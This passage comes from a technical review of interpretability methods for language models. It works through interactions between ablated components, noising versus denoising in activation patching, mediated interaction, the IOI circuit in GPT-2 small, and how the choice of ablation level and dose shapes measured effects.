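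ST is the index that the swaps measure. ST* is the total index in an ideal case where the activations are independent but each keeps its original distribution. B bounds the size of the outputs, and v₀ is a lower bound on their variance in the ideal case. The fidelity error ε_int measures how far a swap departs from a clean replacement of the component. The dependence error ε_dep measures how much the output's variance and the mean squared change would shift if the activations were independent.

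To keep the swaps realistic, the experimenters take each replacement from one of the ten prompts most similar to the original in output and in the sizes of the layers' contributions. They note that this matching reduces ε_int but does not remove ε_dep.

The function x₁ + x₂ shows how large the error can be even with perfect swaps. This table gives the index for x₁ under two ways of choosing the replacement.

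| Correlation r | Ideal index | Replacement from a random prompt | Replacement from a prompt with the same x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.8 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

Matching on x₂ moves the index further from the ideal when r = 0.8, because the replacement differs too little from the original. The matched index measures what x₁ adds once x₂ is known, which differs from x₁'s importance under independence.

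The bound is loose. For bounded variables with r = 0.1 and random replacements, it allows an error of 0.3, while the actual error is 0.045. At r = 0.8 the dependence is too strong for the bound to apply, because its proof assumes that the errors are small relative to v₀.

A total index cannot exceed 1 in the ideal case, so Guo and colleagues treat an estimate above 1 as a sign that something has gone wrong. In GPT-2 small, this excluded 3 of 72 results from interpretation. In the table, the index is 2.5 at r = −0.8, although the function is simple. The two activations usually cancel, so the output varies little, and swapping one of them breaks the cancellation. A name mover and a negative name mover could have this relationship. An estimate below 1 is not much reason to trust an index, because at r = 0.8 the index is wrong by almost half and still falls below 1.

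Guo and colleagues also tested the bound in a simulation where one component feeds another through a connection of adjustable strength. A stronger connection makes the activations more dependent. The bound held in all 16 cases that met the assumptions.

### When one component feeds another

A causal connection can create an interaction even if every operation in the network is linear. Suppose A = 1, B copies A, the output is Y = A + B, and ablating a component sets its value to 0.

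| Ablated | A | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The interaction is 0 − 0 − 1 + 2 = +1. Ablating A with B intact lowers the output by 2, because A reaches the output both directly and through B. When B is already ablated, only the direct path remains, so ablating A lowers the output by only 1.

Writing the output in terms of the switches makes the source of the interaction clear:

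Y = (1 − z_A) + (1 − z_A)(1 − z_B).

The first part is the direct path from A to the output. The product is the path through B, which carries a signal only if both components are on. The network is linear in its activations, but the switches multiply along each path, so a path through five components can create interactions among all five without any non-linear function. If B were γA and the output were αA + βB, the interaction would be βγA, which is what the path through B contributes.

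Independent coin tosses separate the experimenter's choice about A from the choice about B, but the interaction remains because B still reads from A. The +1 is a real property of the network and correctly describes what happens when someone removes both components.

Freezing B removes the interaction. If the experimenter ablates A but holds B at its clean value of 1, the output is 1. The separate effects are then −1 and −1, which add up to the joint effect of −2. But freezing B also changes which effect of A is measured. The −2 in the original table is the total effect of ablating A, including everything that happens downstream, while the −1 with B frozen is the direct effect, which leaves out the path through B.

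One extra run with B frozen can also show why two heads appear redundant. Suppose B is in a later layer than A, and the output is 8 with both heads intact, 7 with either one ablated, and 2 with both ablated. At least two mechanisms could produce these outputs. B might compensate for A, contributing 1 while A works and 5 when A is ablated, with A contributing 5 and the rest of the network 2. Or B's output might be the same whether or not A is ablated, while later layers need a signal from only one of the heads. Ablating A with B frozen at its clean value would give 3 under compensation and 7 if B never changes.

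With Y(A, B frozen) as the output of that run, the interaction splits into two parts:

[Y(AB) − Y(B) − Y(A, B frozen) + Y(∅)] + [Y(A, B frozen) − Y(A)].

The first bracket is the interaction that remains when B cannot respond to A. The second is the effect that passes from A through B, with its sign reversed. The brackets equal 0 and −4 under compensation, and −4 and 0 under the alternative. The backup name movers in the IOI circuit show at least some compensation, since their direct effects grew after Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers.

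*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) studies the closest such connection in a transformer, between a head and the MLP that receives its output in the same layer. The paper defines the interaction as the true result of an ablation, with the MLP recomputed, minus the estimate with the MLP frozen. Ablating only the MLP gives a difference of zero, because the MLP's input has not changed. When the head is ablated, the difference is approximately the MLP's local slope multiplied by the vector the head would have written, with the sign reversed. The error grows at most with the square of the vector's size.

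Khemais's interaction includes a slope term that is first order in the size of the perturbation, and in a linear network this term is the entire difference. Only the error is second order, although Khemais describes the interaction as second order. The definition also differs from the factorial one. In the A and B example, Khemais's interaction is −1 when only A is ablated and 0 when both are, while the factorial interaction is +1.

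The two definitions agree when the ablations are in different layers. Khemais divides the gap between the true result and the frozen estimate into one part for each layer ablated alone, plus a remainder. Because the frozen estimate is additive, the remainder for two layers is the factorial interaction, which is the output with both ablations, minus the output with each one alone, plus the intact output. Khemais derives an exact formula for this interaction but does not prove that it is small. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a pretrained language model, three of five tests on indirect object identification had a measurable interaction between components in different layers.

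Whether to freeze downstream components depends on the purpose of the experiment. To predict the result of pruning A, an experimenter needs the total effect, measured without freezing, because downstream components will also change when A is removed. Freezing them isolates A's direct effect on the output. It can also show which route an effect takes. When Guo and colleagues swapped an early component's activation and held the later layers at their clean values, the swap's mean squared effect fell by 82%, so most of the effect had passed through those layers.

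Freezing has its own drawback, because it puts the network in a state that may never occur without intervention. In the example, A is 0 while B is 1, although B otherwise always copies A. Marginal averaging creates the same kind of unnatural combination, and a non-linear network could respond to it in ways that reveal little about its normal operation.

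## Activation patching read as a two-by-two experiment

Activation patching also creates mismatched states, because it inserts one component's activation from one prompt into a run on another. In the IOI experiments, the clean prompt is a sentence about Mary and John, and the corrupted prompt is the same sentence with three unrelated names. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching. Noising runs the model on the clean prompt and replaces one component's activation with its activation from the corrupted prompt. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and restores one component's clean activation.

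The two directions can rank the same heads very differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues trace the disagreement to an interaction between the component and the rest of the input. The figures for individual heads below come from the November 2026 revision of their study, first posted in June.

### Two factors and four runs

The two factors in a patched run are the prompt that supplies the component's activation and the prompt that supplies everything that bypasses the component. For an attention head, the bypass is the residual stream entering its layer and the outputs of the other heads in that layer. Later layers are not a third factor, because they compute their outputs from the sum of the component's output and the bypass.

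Suppose the component is head A from the first example, and its backup, head B, is the only part of the bypass that matters. The four runs then have the same outputs as in that example.

| | Bypass from clean prompt | Bypass from corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Component from clean prompt | 8 (clean run) | 7 (denoising) |
| Component from corrupted prompt | 7 (noising) | 2 (corrupted run) |

Three quantities follow from these runs:

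- **Natural indirect effect (NIE):** the clean run minus the noised run, 8 − 7 = 1.
- **Pure indirect effect (PIE):** the denoised run minus the corrupted run, 7 − 2 = 5.
- **Mediated interaction (INT):** the clean run minus both patched runs plus the corrupted run, 8 − 7 − 7 + 2 = −4.

The two effects are clean minus corrupted, so a positive value means the component helps. Earlier sections use the opposite sign for ablation effects, but INT has the same sign under both conventions because it is a two-way interaction.

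It follows that NIE = PIE + INT. Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the PIE as the component's own effect and INT as something that noising mixes into it. In factorial terms, the NIE and PIE have equal standing because both are simple effects of the component, the NIE with the bypass clean and the PIE with it corrupted. If the equation is written as PIE = NIE − INT, denoising would appear to be the measure with the interaction mixed in. The main effect is the average of the NIE and PIE, which is 3 here. INT is −4 under every definition of interaction given so far, since there is no third factor to average over.

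With two factors, the main effects also add up to the total effect, which they did not do for three heads. The component and the bypass each have a main effect of 3, and the clean and corrupted runs differ by 6.

The values for L9H9 (head 9 in layer 9), the strongest of the three name movers, resemble those for head A. L9H9's clean activation adds 0.294 to the logit difference when the bypass is clean and 2.575 when the bypass is corrupted. INT is therefore −2.281, and the main effect is about 1.43. Among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, L9H9 ranks twelfth by its noising effect and first by its denoising effect.

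### The same contrast in epidemiology

The names of these effects come from causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an exposure's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives Tyler VanderWeele's formula for mediated interaction, which is the same combination of four outcomes as INT. VanderWeele splits a total effect into four parts. One of them, the reference interaction, is zero if the mediator's reference level is the value it takes without the exposure. The other three parts are then the pure indirect effect, a direct effect and INT. In the example they are 5, 5 and −4, which sum to the total effect of 6.

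Epidemiologists have often treated mediated interaction as a nuisance. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that it can describe a real process, with clownfish as one example. All clownfish are born male, and one adult male in a group becomes female. The group of males is the exposure, the female is the mediator, and offspring are the outcome. A female without males would have no offspring, so the pure indirect effect is zero and the whole effect is interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the same view of INT and recommend interpreting it rather than trying to remove it.

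The number of simple effects grows with the number of mediators. For two mediators, *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* lists eight versions of the indirect effect through the first mediator alone, one for each combination of states of the other three paths. According to the paper, if every path's effect is measured with all the other paths off, the effects generally do not sum to the total effect.

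### When the interaction is small

Let δ_M be the difference between the component's clean and corrupted activations, δ_B the same difference for the bypass, and Ψ the function that maps the residual stream to the output. The four runs are the corners of a parallelogram with sides δ_M and δ_B, and INT depends on how sharply Ψ curves between those corners.

Now move from the corrupted run towards the clean one gradually, by a fraction s of δ_M and a fraction t of δ_B. The denoising effect is the total change in output as s goes from 0 to 1 with t = 0, and the noising effect is the same change with t = 1. They differ only if changing t alters the slope in s, and the mixed second derivative measures exactly that. Adding it up over the parallelogram gives

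INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where H̄ is the average matrix of second derivatives of Ψ. If Ψ were the product of two numbers, for example, INT would be the change in one multiplied by the change in the other. The formula also implies a bound:

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ ‖δ_B‖ max ‖∇²Ψ‖.

The last factor is the greatest curvature in any direction at any point of the parallelogram. The bound is probably loose in practice, because the two differences are unlikely to point in the most curved direction. It still implies that INT must be small if either difference is small and the curvature is moderate.

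INT is zero if either the component or the bypass has the same value on both prompts. It is also zero if the effects of changing the two are additive everywhere on the parallelogram, as they are when Ψ is linear there. But INT can also be zero because positive and negative curvature cancel, so INT = 0 does not prove that the component and the bypass have additive effects.

The June version of the study stated that INT vanishes in transformers compiled by Tracr, a tool that turns hand-written programs into network weights, because these networks are piecewise linear. Piecewise linearity is not enough, since the function max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) is piecewise linear but acts as an AND gate for inputs of 0 and 1, with an interaction of +1. The November revision, which covers 129 compiled programs, requires additivity across the whole parallelogram. A benchmark built from such programs could therefore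 contain strong interactions or none, depending on what the programs compute.

### Rank correlations between the two directions

The June version also compared the noising and denoising rankings of attention heads on several tasks, using GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. A Spearman correlation of 1 would mean both directions put the heads in the same order.

| Task | Change in the corrupted prompt | Correlation |
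|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word from singular to plural | 0.989 |
| IOI | The two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A different profession | 0.826 |
| Greater-than | Last two digits of a year become 01 | 0.517 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the prompts are. The two IOI rows support this, because they differ only in the corruption. The choice of corrupted prompt is therefore part of the experimental design. The greater-than row fits less well, because its correlation is low even though its prompts differ by only two digits, about as little as the agreement prompts do. The bound depends on distances between activations, which can be large even when the prompts are worded similarly.

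A low correlation can also exaggerate the disagreement. In the revised IOI results, the heads ranked 19th to 133rd by denoising all have effects between −0.021 and +0.020. The order of these 115 heads has little practical meaning, but they make up most of the ranking.

### What each ranking misses in the IOI circuit

The disagreement among the important heads is real and corresponds to their roles. These ranges show average effects across 1,000 prompt pairs, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt.

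| Heads | Denoising (PIE) | Noising (NIE) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.821 to 2.575 | −0.473 to 0.378 | −2.281 to −0.443 |
| 8 backups | −0.361 to 0.481 | −0.359 to 0.336 | −0.368 to 0.181 |
| 4 S-inhibition heads | −0.021 to 0.254 | 0.505 to 1.214 | 0.378 to 1.236 |
| 9 duplicate token, induction and previous token heads | −0.142 to 0.020 | 0.059 to 1.082 | 0.067 to 1.062 |
| 2 negative name movers | −1.614 to −0.849 | −1.249 to −0.828 | 0.021 to 0.365 |

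Name movers look important when denoised and unimportant when noised. The clean activation of one of them, L9H6, raises the logit difference by 1.085 when the bypass is corrupted but lowers it by 0.473 when the bypass is clean. Backups could produce this pattern, but so could the negative name movers, which Wang and colleagues found to oppose the answer less after the name movers were knocked out.

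The heads earlier in the circuit show the opposite pattern. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the corrupted prompt has no repeated name for them to work with. Their denoising effects are also low because the corrupted prompt usually contains neither Mary nor John. A restored duplicate token head can still send its signal, but later heads have no Mary to copy. Restoring a name mover avoids this problem because, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, a component's clean activation already reflects the clean versions of everything before it. L9H9's large PIE therefore includes the contributions of the S-inhibition heads and the heads that feed them.

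We can test each ranking by counting how many of the circuit's 26 heads are in its top 26. The noising top 26 includes 19 of them and omits L9H6, four backup heads and both negative name movers. The denoising top 26 includes 14 and omits eight of the nine earliest heads, both negative name movers, the backup head L11H2 and the S-inhibition head L8H6, which ranks first under noising.

Some of these misses come from ranking by signed effect, which puts the most harmful heads last. Ranking by absolute size would move four of the seven heads that noising misses into the top 14, but it would not add the early heads whose denoising effects are close to zero. The main effect is less extreme in such cases, at 0.60 for L8H6 and 0.31 for L9H6.

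The PIE also varies a lot across prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads, its standard deviation is larger than its average.

### Interactions between particular heads

INT measures how a component interacts with everything that bypasses it, so it cannot identify which other component is responsible. For that purpose Vaidyanathan and colleagues define a cross-interaction, xINT. For heads A and B it is

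xINT(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(AB) − Y(∅).

Here, ablating a head means noising it, while all other components start from the clean prompt. The interaction between two heads is the Möbius dividend from the intact anchor with its sign reversed, because the study measures damage. The same holds for larger sets.

The two measures have opposite signs for the same arrangement, so the paper is easy to misread. For the redundant heads A and B, INT is −4, but the cross-interaction is 7 + 7 − 2 − 8 = +4.

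Heads in series should have negative cross-interactions, even in a purely linear chain. The interaction is negative for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head. The strongest is −0.503, between L8H6 and the induction head L5H5. Ablating them separately reduces performance by 1.214 and 1.082, while ablating both reduces it by 1.793, less than the sum of 2.296.

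*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports a compatible pattern for ten IOI heads under mean ablation. Pairs of name movers and pairs of S-inhibition heads were mostly redundant, while the two roles from the earliest part of the circuit mostly depended on each other.

The S-inhibition heads have positive cross-interactions with both negative name movers, which a serial connection explains better than mutual backup does. Ablating the negative name mover L10H7 raises the logit difference by 1.249 in the intact model, but by only 0.619 when the S-inhibition head L8H6 is already ablated. L10H7 seems to depend on L8H6's signal to locate the name it suppresses. In the linear chain of the previous section, the interaction is βγA, where β is the later component's effect on the output, so the interaction's sign reverses when that component is harmful. Interpreting the sign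 of a cross-interaction therefore requires knowing whether each head helps.

The revision also tests the method on a circuit that has no earlier group ablations to compare with. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small continues a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should prefer endings above 32. Ablating MLP 1 lowers the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107. The cross-interaction of +0.216 suggests that the functions of MLPs 1 and 2 overlap. MLP 0 has negative cross-interactions with MLPs 1, 2 and 3, as expected if those three depend on MLP 0.

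### True and apparent backups

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the IOI backup heads by treating the three name movers as a single factor. This table gives each backup head's contribution to the logit difference before and after ablating that group. The contribution after ablation is the contribution before it plus the cross-interaction.

| Head | Name movers intact | Name movers ablated | Cross-interaction | INT |
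|---|---|---|---|---|
| L11H2 | −0.359 | 0.237 | +0.596 | +0.002 |
| L10H2 | 0.052 | 0.312 | +0.260 | −0.074 |
| L10H6 | 0.177 | 0.274 | +0.097 | −0.132 |
| L11H9 | 0.045 | 0.111 | +0.066 | +0.015 |
| L9H7 | 0.336 | 0.364 | +0.028 | +0.181 |
| L10H1 | 0.110 | 0.127 | +0.017 | −0.146 |
| L9H0 | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 | −0.100 |
| L10H10 | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 | −0.368 |

L11H2 changes the most, from opposing the right answer to supporting it. L10H10, which resembles a name mover, does not change measurably. Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their direct effects after the knockout, so a head could be chosen even if the knockout had not changed it.

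INT gives almost the opposite impression, since it is most negative for L10H10 and nearly zero for L11H2. This is because each of the four runs in its definition fixes the head's own activation at its clean or corrupted value, so the head cannot respond to the loss of a name mover. INT for a later head therefore corresponds to the part of the interaction that remained when B was frozen in the previous section. In the example where B compensated for A, that part was 0 and the full interaction was −4. A backup's response can affect the INT of an earlier head that it compensates for, but not the backup's own INT.

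Testing a head against the whole group also matters, because L11H2's cross-interaction with L9H9 alone is only 0.008. Gong and colleagues prove that when a group is removed, a head's effect changes by the sum of all the dividends that link the head to members of the group. With three name movers there are seven such dividends, from three pairs, three triples and one set of four. Two runs with the group ablated, one with the backup intact and one without it, capture all seven.

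Gong and colleagues' ranking found the eight documented backups far better than chance. This could happen even if those heads barely increase their support for Mary, because the score measures the size of a head's effect on the model's whole output distribution, not just the difference between two names. Gong and colleagues also zeroed heads instead of patching in activations from another prompt. Their result depends on which heads are removed. When they removed other sets of three heads matched for damage and depth, the probability of ranking a backup above another head fell from 0.94 to about 0.40.

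### The circuit against the other heads

The same design works for groups of components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, the other 118 heads, and all 144 together.

| Loss of logit difference | Circuit intact | Circuit ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Other heads intact | 0 | 4.75 |
| Other heads ablated | 1.44 | 3.68 |

With the circuit intact, the other 118 heads help by 1.44. With the circuit ablated, they hurt by about 1.08, because ablating them too recovers some of the loss. (Differences between totals can be off by 0.01 because the totals are rounded.) The main effect of these heads is the average of 1.44 and −1.08, which is only 0.18 even though they matter in both states, because the two effects have opposite signs.

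The cross-interaction is about −2.5, and a negative value is expected for parts in series. But in a simple series the second ablation would make no difference, and here it improves the output. We therefore can't tell from a negative cross-interaction whether heads have stopped mattering or started to do harm.

This also affects tests of whether a circuit is complete. One common test removes the circuit and measures the damage, assuming that more damage means fewer missing parts. Here, removing the circuit does almost 30% more damage than removing every head. Some of the 4.75 therefore comes from the remaining heads, not just from losing the circuit's contribution.

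### AND gates and OR gates

The logic gates of Heimersheim and Nanda also explain why noising and denoising differ. Corrupting either input of an AND gate breaks it, and if both are corrupted, restoring only one doesn't repair it. An OR gate still works when one input is corrupted, so noising a single input has no effect, while restoring either input is enough to repair the gate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added a third type, the ADDER, whose inputs contribute separately. Each gate corresponds to a pattern of simple effects.

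| Gate | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues use this to classify the connections between components. They search for a circuit once by noising and once by denoising. Connections found only by noising count as AND, those found only by denoising count as OR, and those found by both count as ADDER. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the same scheme.

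Experiments on IOI gave it some support. Removing one connection from an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two, and removing one from an OR gate did little. The OR gates mostly combined heads with the same function, while the AND gates combined heads with different functions. The circuits from the combined search were more complete than those from noising alone, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these circuits did not reproduce the model's behaviour any better.

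However, the classification depends on a cutoff. Chen and colleagues keep the two searches about equal in size because otherwise many ADDER connections end up in the wrong class. Even with equal sizes, the classification can miss strong interactions. Applying the same rule to the top 26 heads from each direction classifies both L9H9 and L5H5 as ADDERs because they appear in both lists, yet their INT values of −2.281 and +1.062 are among the strongest in the circuit. INT preserves the sign and size of these interactions, and computing it requires no extra runs once both directions have been measured.

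Chen and colleagues also state that any circuit is a combination of the three gates. Switching on an input never lowers the output of any of these gates, but L9H6 raises the output in one context and lowers it in the other, and so do the 118 heads outside the circuit. The negative name movers do not fit either. L10H7, for example, has a positive INT, like an input to an AND gate, but only because it lowers the output less when the bypass is clean.

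The gates are still a reasonable first description of components that help in both contexts. For these components, a negative INT is a sign of overlap and a positive INT is a sign of dependence.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues caution that the patterns in INT were interpretable largely because Wang and colleagues had already sorted the IOI heads into distinct roles. In a network where each function is spread over many components, INT would mix several relationships together. They also say that measuring INT is "not an escape hatch from combinatorial search". Noising and denoising all 144 heads takes 290 runs per prompt pair, including the clean and corrupted runs. That is few enough for a first screen, but the screen would miss L11H2 because its INT is 0.002.

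## Choice of ablation level and output scale

INT compares a head's activation on the clean prompt with its activation on one corrupted prompt. Replacing the corrupted activation with zero could change the interaction. An interaction depends on the levels the components take and the scale of the output, as well as on the components themselves.

Suppose an experimenter weakens heads A and B instead of removing them, moving each head's output halfway towards its ablated value. If the polynomial for the two heads also holds for fractional switches, the output is

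Y = 8 − z_A − z_B − 4z_A z_B.

Weakening one head gives 7.5, and weakening both gives 6. Each separate effect halves, from −1 to −0.5, but the interaction falls to a quarter, from −4 to −1, because it depends on the product of the two changes. A gentler ablation can therefore make the same network look closer to additive.

### Kinds of ablation as "off" levels

| Ablation | What replaces the component's output |
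|---|---|
| Zero | Zero |
| Mean | Its average over a set of prompts |
| Resample | Its value on a randomly drawn prompt |
| Counterfactual | Its value on a matched prompt without the relevant information |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes the component's information about the prompt. Spoofing inserts false information, so that later layers process the prompt as if it were a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

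Zero, mean and resample ablation all use a replacement that does not depend on the prompt, so they remove all the information the component carried about the prompt. If one does more damage than another, the excess must come from spoofing. This is the argument for optimal ablation, which uses the constant that gives the lowest expected loss. No other replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower expected loss, since the expected loss from a random replacement is an average over constants, and an average can't be lower than the minimum.

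Li and Janson compared the methods on every head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. They measured damage as the loss of the ablated model relative to the intact model's own predictions.

| Ablation | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
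| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, then, about eight-ninths of the damage from zeroing is spoofing. Heimersheim and Nanda also observe that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and they generally prefer counterfactual prompts. But a counterfactual prompt only reveals components that behave differently on the two prompts. In their example, swapping activations between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two politicians, but misses components that detect a political leader or help prepare the model to name a country. Zeroing could reveal all of these components, but it would not show which role each one plays.

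Mean and resample ablation can give different results even when they draw on the same prompts. Mean ablation averages the activation and then runs the network, while resampling runs the network on each activation and then averages the outputs. If the output is x² and the activation x is +1 and −1 equally often, mean ablation gives 0 and resampling gives 1. The two agree whenever the output is linear in the activation, so a gap between them suggests that it is nonlinear.

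In a factorial experiment, each factor must have the same "off" level in every run, but with optimal ablation, the best constant for component A may change once B is also off. Searching for new constants for each set of components can only lower the loss from the joint ablation. This makes the joint damage look smaller relative to the separate damages, so components can seem to be in series when they are not. Choosing one constant per component and keeping it fixed avoids this problem.

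A two-level experiment doesn't measure the output between the levels, whichever two are chosen. If the output is 8 with a head intact and 2 with it ablated, the output at half strength could be 5, 8, or less than 2. A two-level experiment can also miss interactions. For example, suppose the output includes the term 16z_A(1 − z_A)z_B(1 − z_B), where z_A and z_B are the strengths of heads A and B, from 0 (ablated) to 1 (intact). This term is zero whenever either head is fully on or fully off, so it doesn't affect any of the four runs of a 2×2 experiment, but it adds 1 to the output when both heads are at half strength.

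### Swapping and zeroing the same component

Guo and colleagues deliberately used two "off" levels. In GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-1.5B, they treated each attention layer and each MLP layer as one component. For each of 500 matched pairs of prompts, they replaced the component's output at the last token with its value on the paired prompt in one run and with zero in another. They measured the model's output as the logit difference.

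Each intervention gives an estimate of the total index, based on the mean squared change in the output. Guo and colleagues classify a component by the sign of the swap index minus the zero index. If the difference is positive, the component is a carrier of content, because the wrong content does more harm than no content. If it is negative, the component is a substrate, meaning that removing its output does more harm than swapping in the wrong content.

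The main example is the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small in factual recall. The model completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". When this layer's output was replaced with its output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in", the right answer fell from first place to 95th. Over all the pairs, the swap index was 0.181 and the zero index was 0.078, so the layer's measured importance depended heavily on the method.

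| Method | Rank of the first MLP layer among 24 components |
|---|---|
| Swap index | 1 |
| Zero ablation | 9 |
| Direct logit attribution (what a component writes straight to the logits) | 11 |
| AtP* (a gradient-based approximation to patching) | 13 |

Guo and colleagues attribute the gap between first and ninth place to the difference between replacing and deleting. However, this layer also ranks first by the zero index. No other component in GPT-2 small has a swap index much above 0.044 on this task, and none has a difference below −0.007, so no other zero index can come close to 0.078. Its ninth place probably comes from ranking components by their average drop in the logit margin, as the paper's pruning experiment does. Gains and losses on different prompts cancel in an average but not in a mean square, so the change of rank probably reflects the choice of summary more than the choice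 of "off" level.

The sign of the difference compares two levels, but it can be positive even when false content is not especially harmful. Suppose a component adds u to the output, where u has mean μ and variance σ² across prompts. Zeroing the component changes the output by u, which has a mean square of σ² + μ². Swapping in an independent draw u′ from the same distribution changes the output by u − u′, which has a mean square of 2σ². The difference is therefore positive exactly when σ > |μ|, and a component with μ = 0 has a swap index twice as large as its zero index. A theorem in the paper makes the same comparison under more general assumptions.

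The first MLP layer does not fit this linear model. Its swap index is 2.31 times its zero index, above the linear model's maximum of 2. Mean ablation also does more damage than zeroing. Under the linear model it should do no more, because it leaves a mean square of only σ².

| Replacement for the first MLP layer's output | Index |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.078 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.101 |
| Average over prompts | 0.103 |
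| Value from a matched factual prompt | 0.181 |
| Value from an IOI prompt | 0.196 |
| Value from a random factual prompt | 0.202 |

(The figure for the average comes from a repeat of the experiment in which the matched swap gave 0.170.) These departures suggest curvature, which weakens the theorem's link between the sign and the two roles. Guo and colleagues also checked the classification with mean ablation instead of zeroing, and the difference stayed positive. That result is weak evidence for the classification, because under the linear model the swap index exceeds the mean index for any component whose contribution varies.

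In the more informative experiment, Guo and colleagues varied what the two prompts had in common. Each factual prompt combines a subject, such as Yahoo! Tech, with a relation, such as ownership. They took 150 prompts about 47 subjects, each appearing with at least three relations, and formed 141 pairs of each type.

| What the two prompts share | Swap index, first MLP layer | Swap index, attention layer 9 |
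|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.214 | 0.067 |
| Subject | 0.172 | 0.014 |
| Relation | 0.081 | 0.067 |

Swapping the first MLP layer's output matters mainly when the relation changes, and swapping attention layer 9's output matters only when the subject changes. This pattern does not depend on the comparison with zeroing, and it shows what kind of content each layer carries much more precisely than a single index can. However, the "relation" that the first MLP layer carries may be little more than the prompt's last word. At the last token, the layer's input is that token's embedding plus whatever the first attention layer has added, and prompts about different relations often end in different words, such as "by" and "in". Testing pairs of prompts that have different relations but the same last word would show whether the layer carries the relation or just the word.

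The sign of the difference changes with the task. On IOI, the difference is −0.122 for the first MLP layer and +0.446 for attention layer 9. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first MLP layer again has a positive difference on factual recall, but the first attention layer has the largest swap effect and a strongly negative difference. Under the paper's rule, that attention layer is a substrate, so the evidence for an early content carrier in both models comes from the MLP layers.

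### Ablations as doses

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* replaces the list of "off" levels with a continuous scale. In the study, four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false. Each statement was paired with one that differed only in the fact asserted and had the opposite answer. In each model, one or two neurons, which the paper calls the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict.

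For each pair, let m be the midpoint of a core neuron's two activations, and let Δ be its activation on the partner minus its activation on the original. Replacing the activation with a value v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

The dose is +1 for the original value, −1 for the partner's value, and 0 for their midpoint, where nothing distinguishes true from false. Every ablation falls somewhere on this scale, but the experimenter usually doesn't choose where. Here are two pairs with the same midpoint.

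| Activation on the original and the partner | Dose from zeroing | Dose from replacing with 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | −2 | −0.2 |
| 2.1 and 1.9 | −20 | −2 |

Zeroing moves the activation far past the partner's value in both cases, and much further for the pair whose activations barely differ. Mean ablation has the same problem on a smaller scale, and resampling adds random variation from the choice of sample. An average over prompts therefore combines the effects of interventions of very different sizes.

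The experimenters set the core to a series of doses and measured the contributions of units in later layers, where a unit is a neuron or another fixed direction that a component writes to the residual stream. A unit's contribution E is the fall in the verdict margin when its activation takes the value it has on the partner statement, with the partner's core moved symmetrically about the midpoint. Between λ = −1 and λ = +1, the range between the pair's own activations, the contribution was close to a straight line:

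E(λ) = own + γλ.

The slope γ is a form of interaction, since it measures how much the unit's effect changes between the core's full signal and none. The unit's replacement value also shifts with the dose, so γ is not quite a contrast between fixed levels. A unit with a negative slope, which the paper calls a counterweight, supports the verdict less when the core's signal is strong. The paper calls units with a positive slope relays.

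Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The units were chosen because they promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood, so this ratio may not hold for the rest of the network.

The experimenters fitted the lines to responses at doses of +1, 0 and −1, with separate intercepts for true and false statements. They then ran doses of +½ and −½, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance in the new measurements, depending on the model. This rules out a sharp threshold for most units. However, a quadratic through the same three doses predicted the new measurements better, with a precision-weighted squared error about one-sixth as large. The curvature is real but small, and allowing for it changes the typical slope by less than 3%. The responses level off beyond λ = −1, and only ten of the 68 units stay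 on their lines.

A linear network would also produce a straight line. If a unit copies part of the core's signal and passes it on, its contribution is proportional to that signal. These networks therefore behave almost linearly over the natural range, at least for this task and these units. A two-level experiment would have given approximately the same slopes, but it could not have shown that the response between the levels was smooth.

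### Two core neurons at different doses

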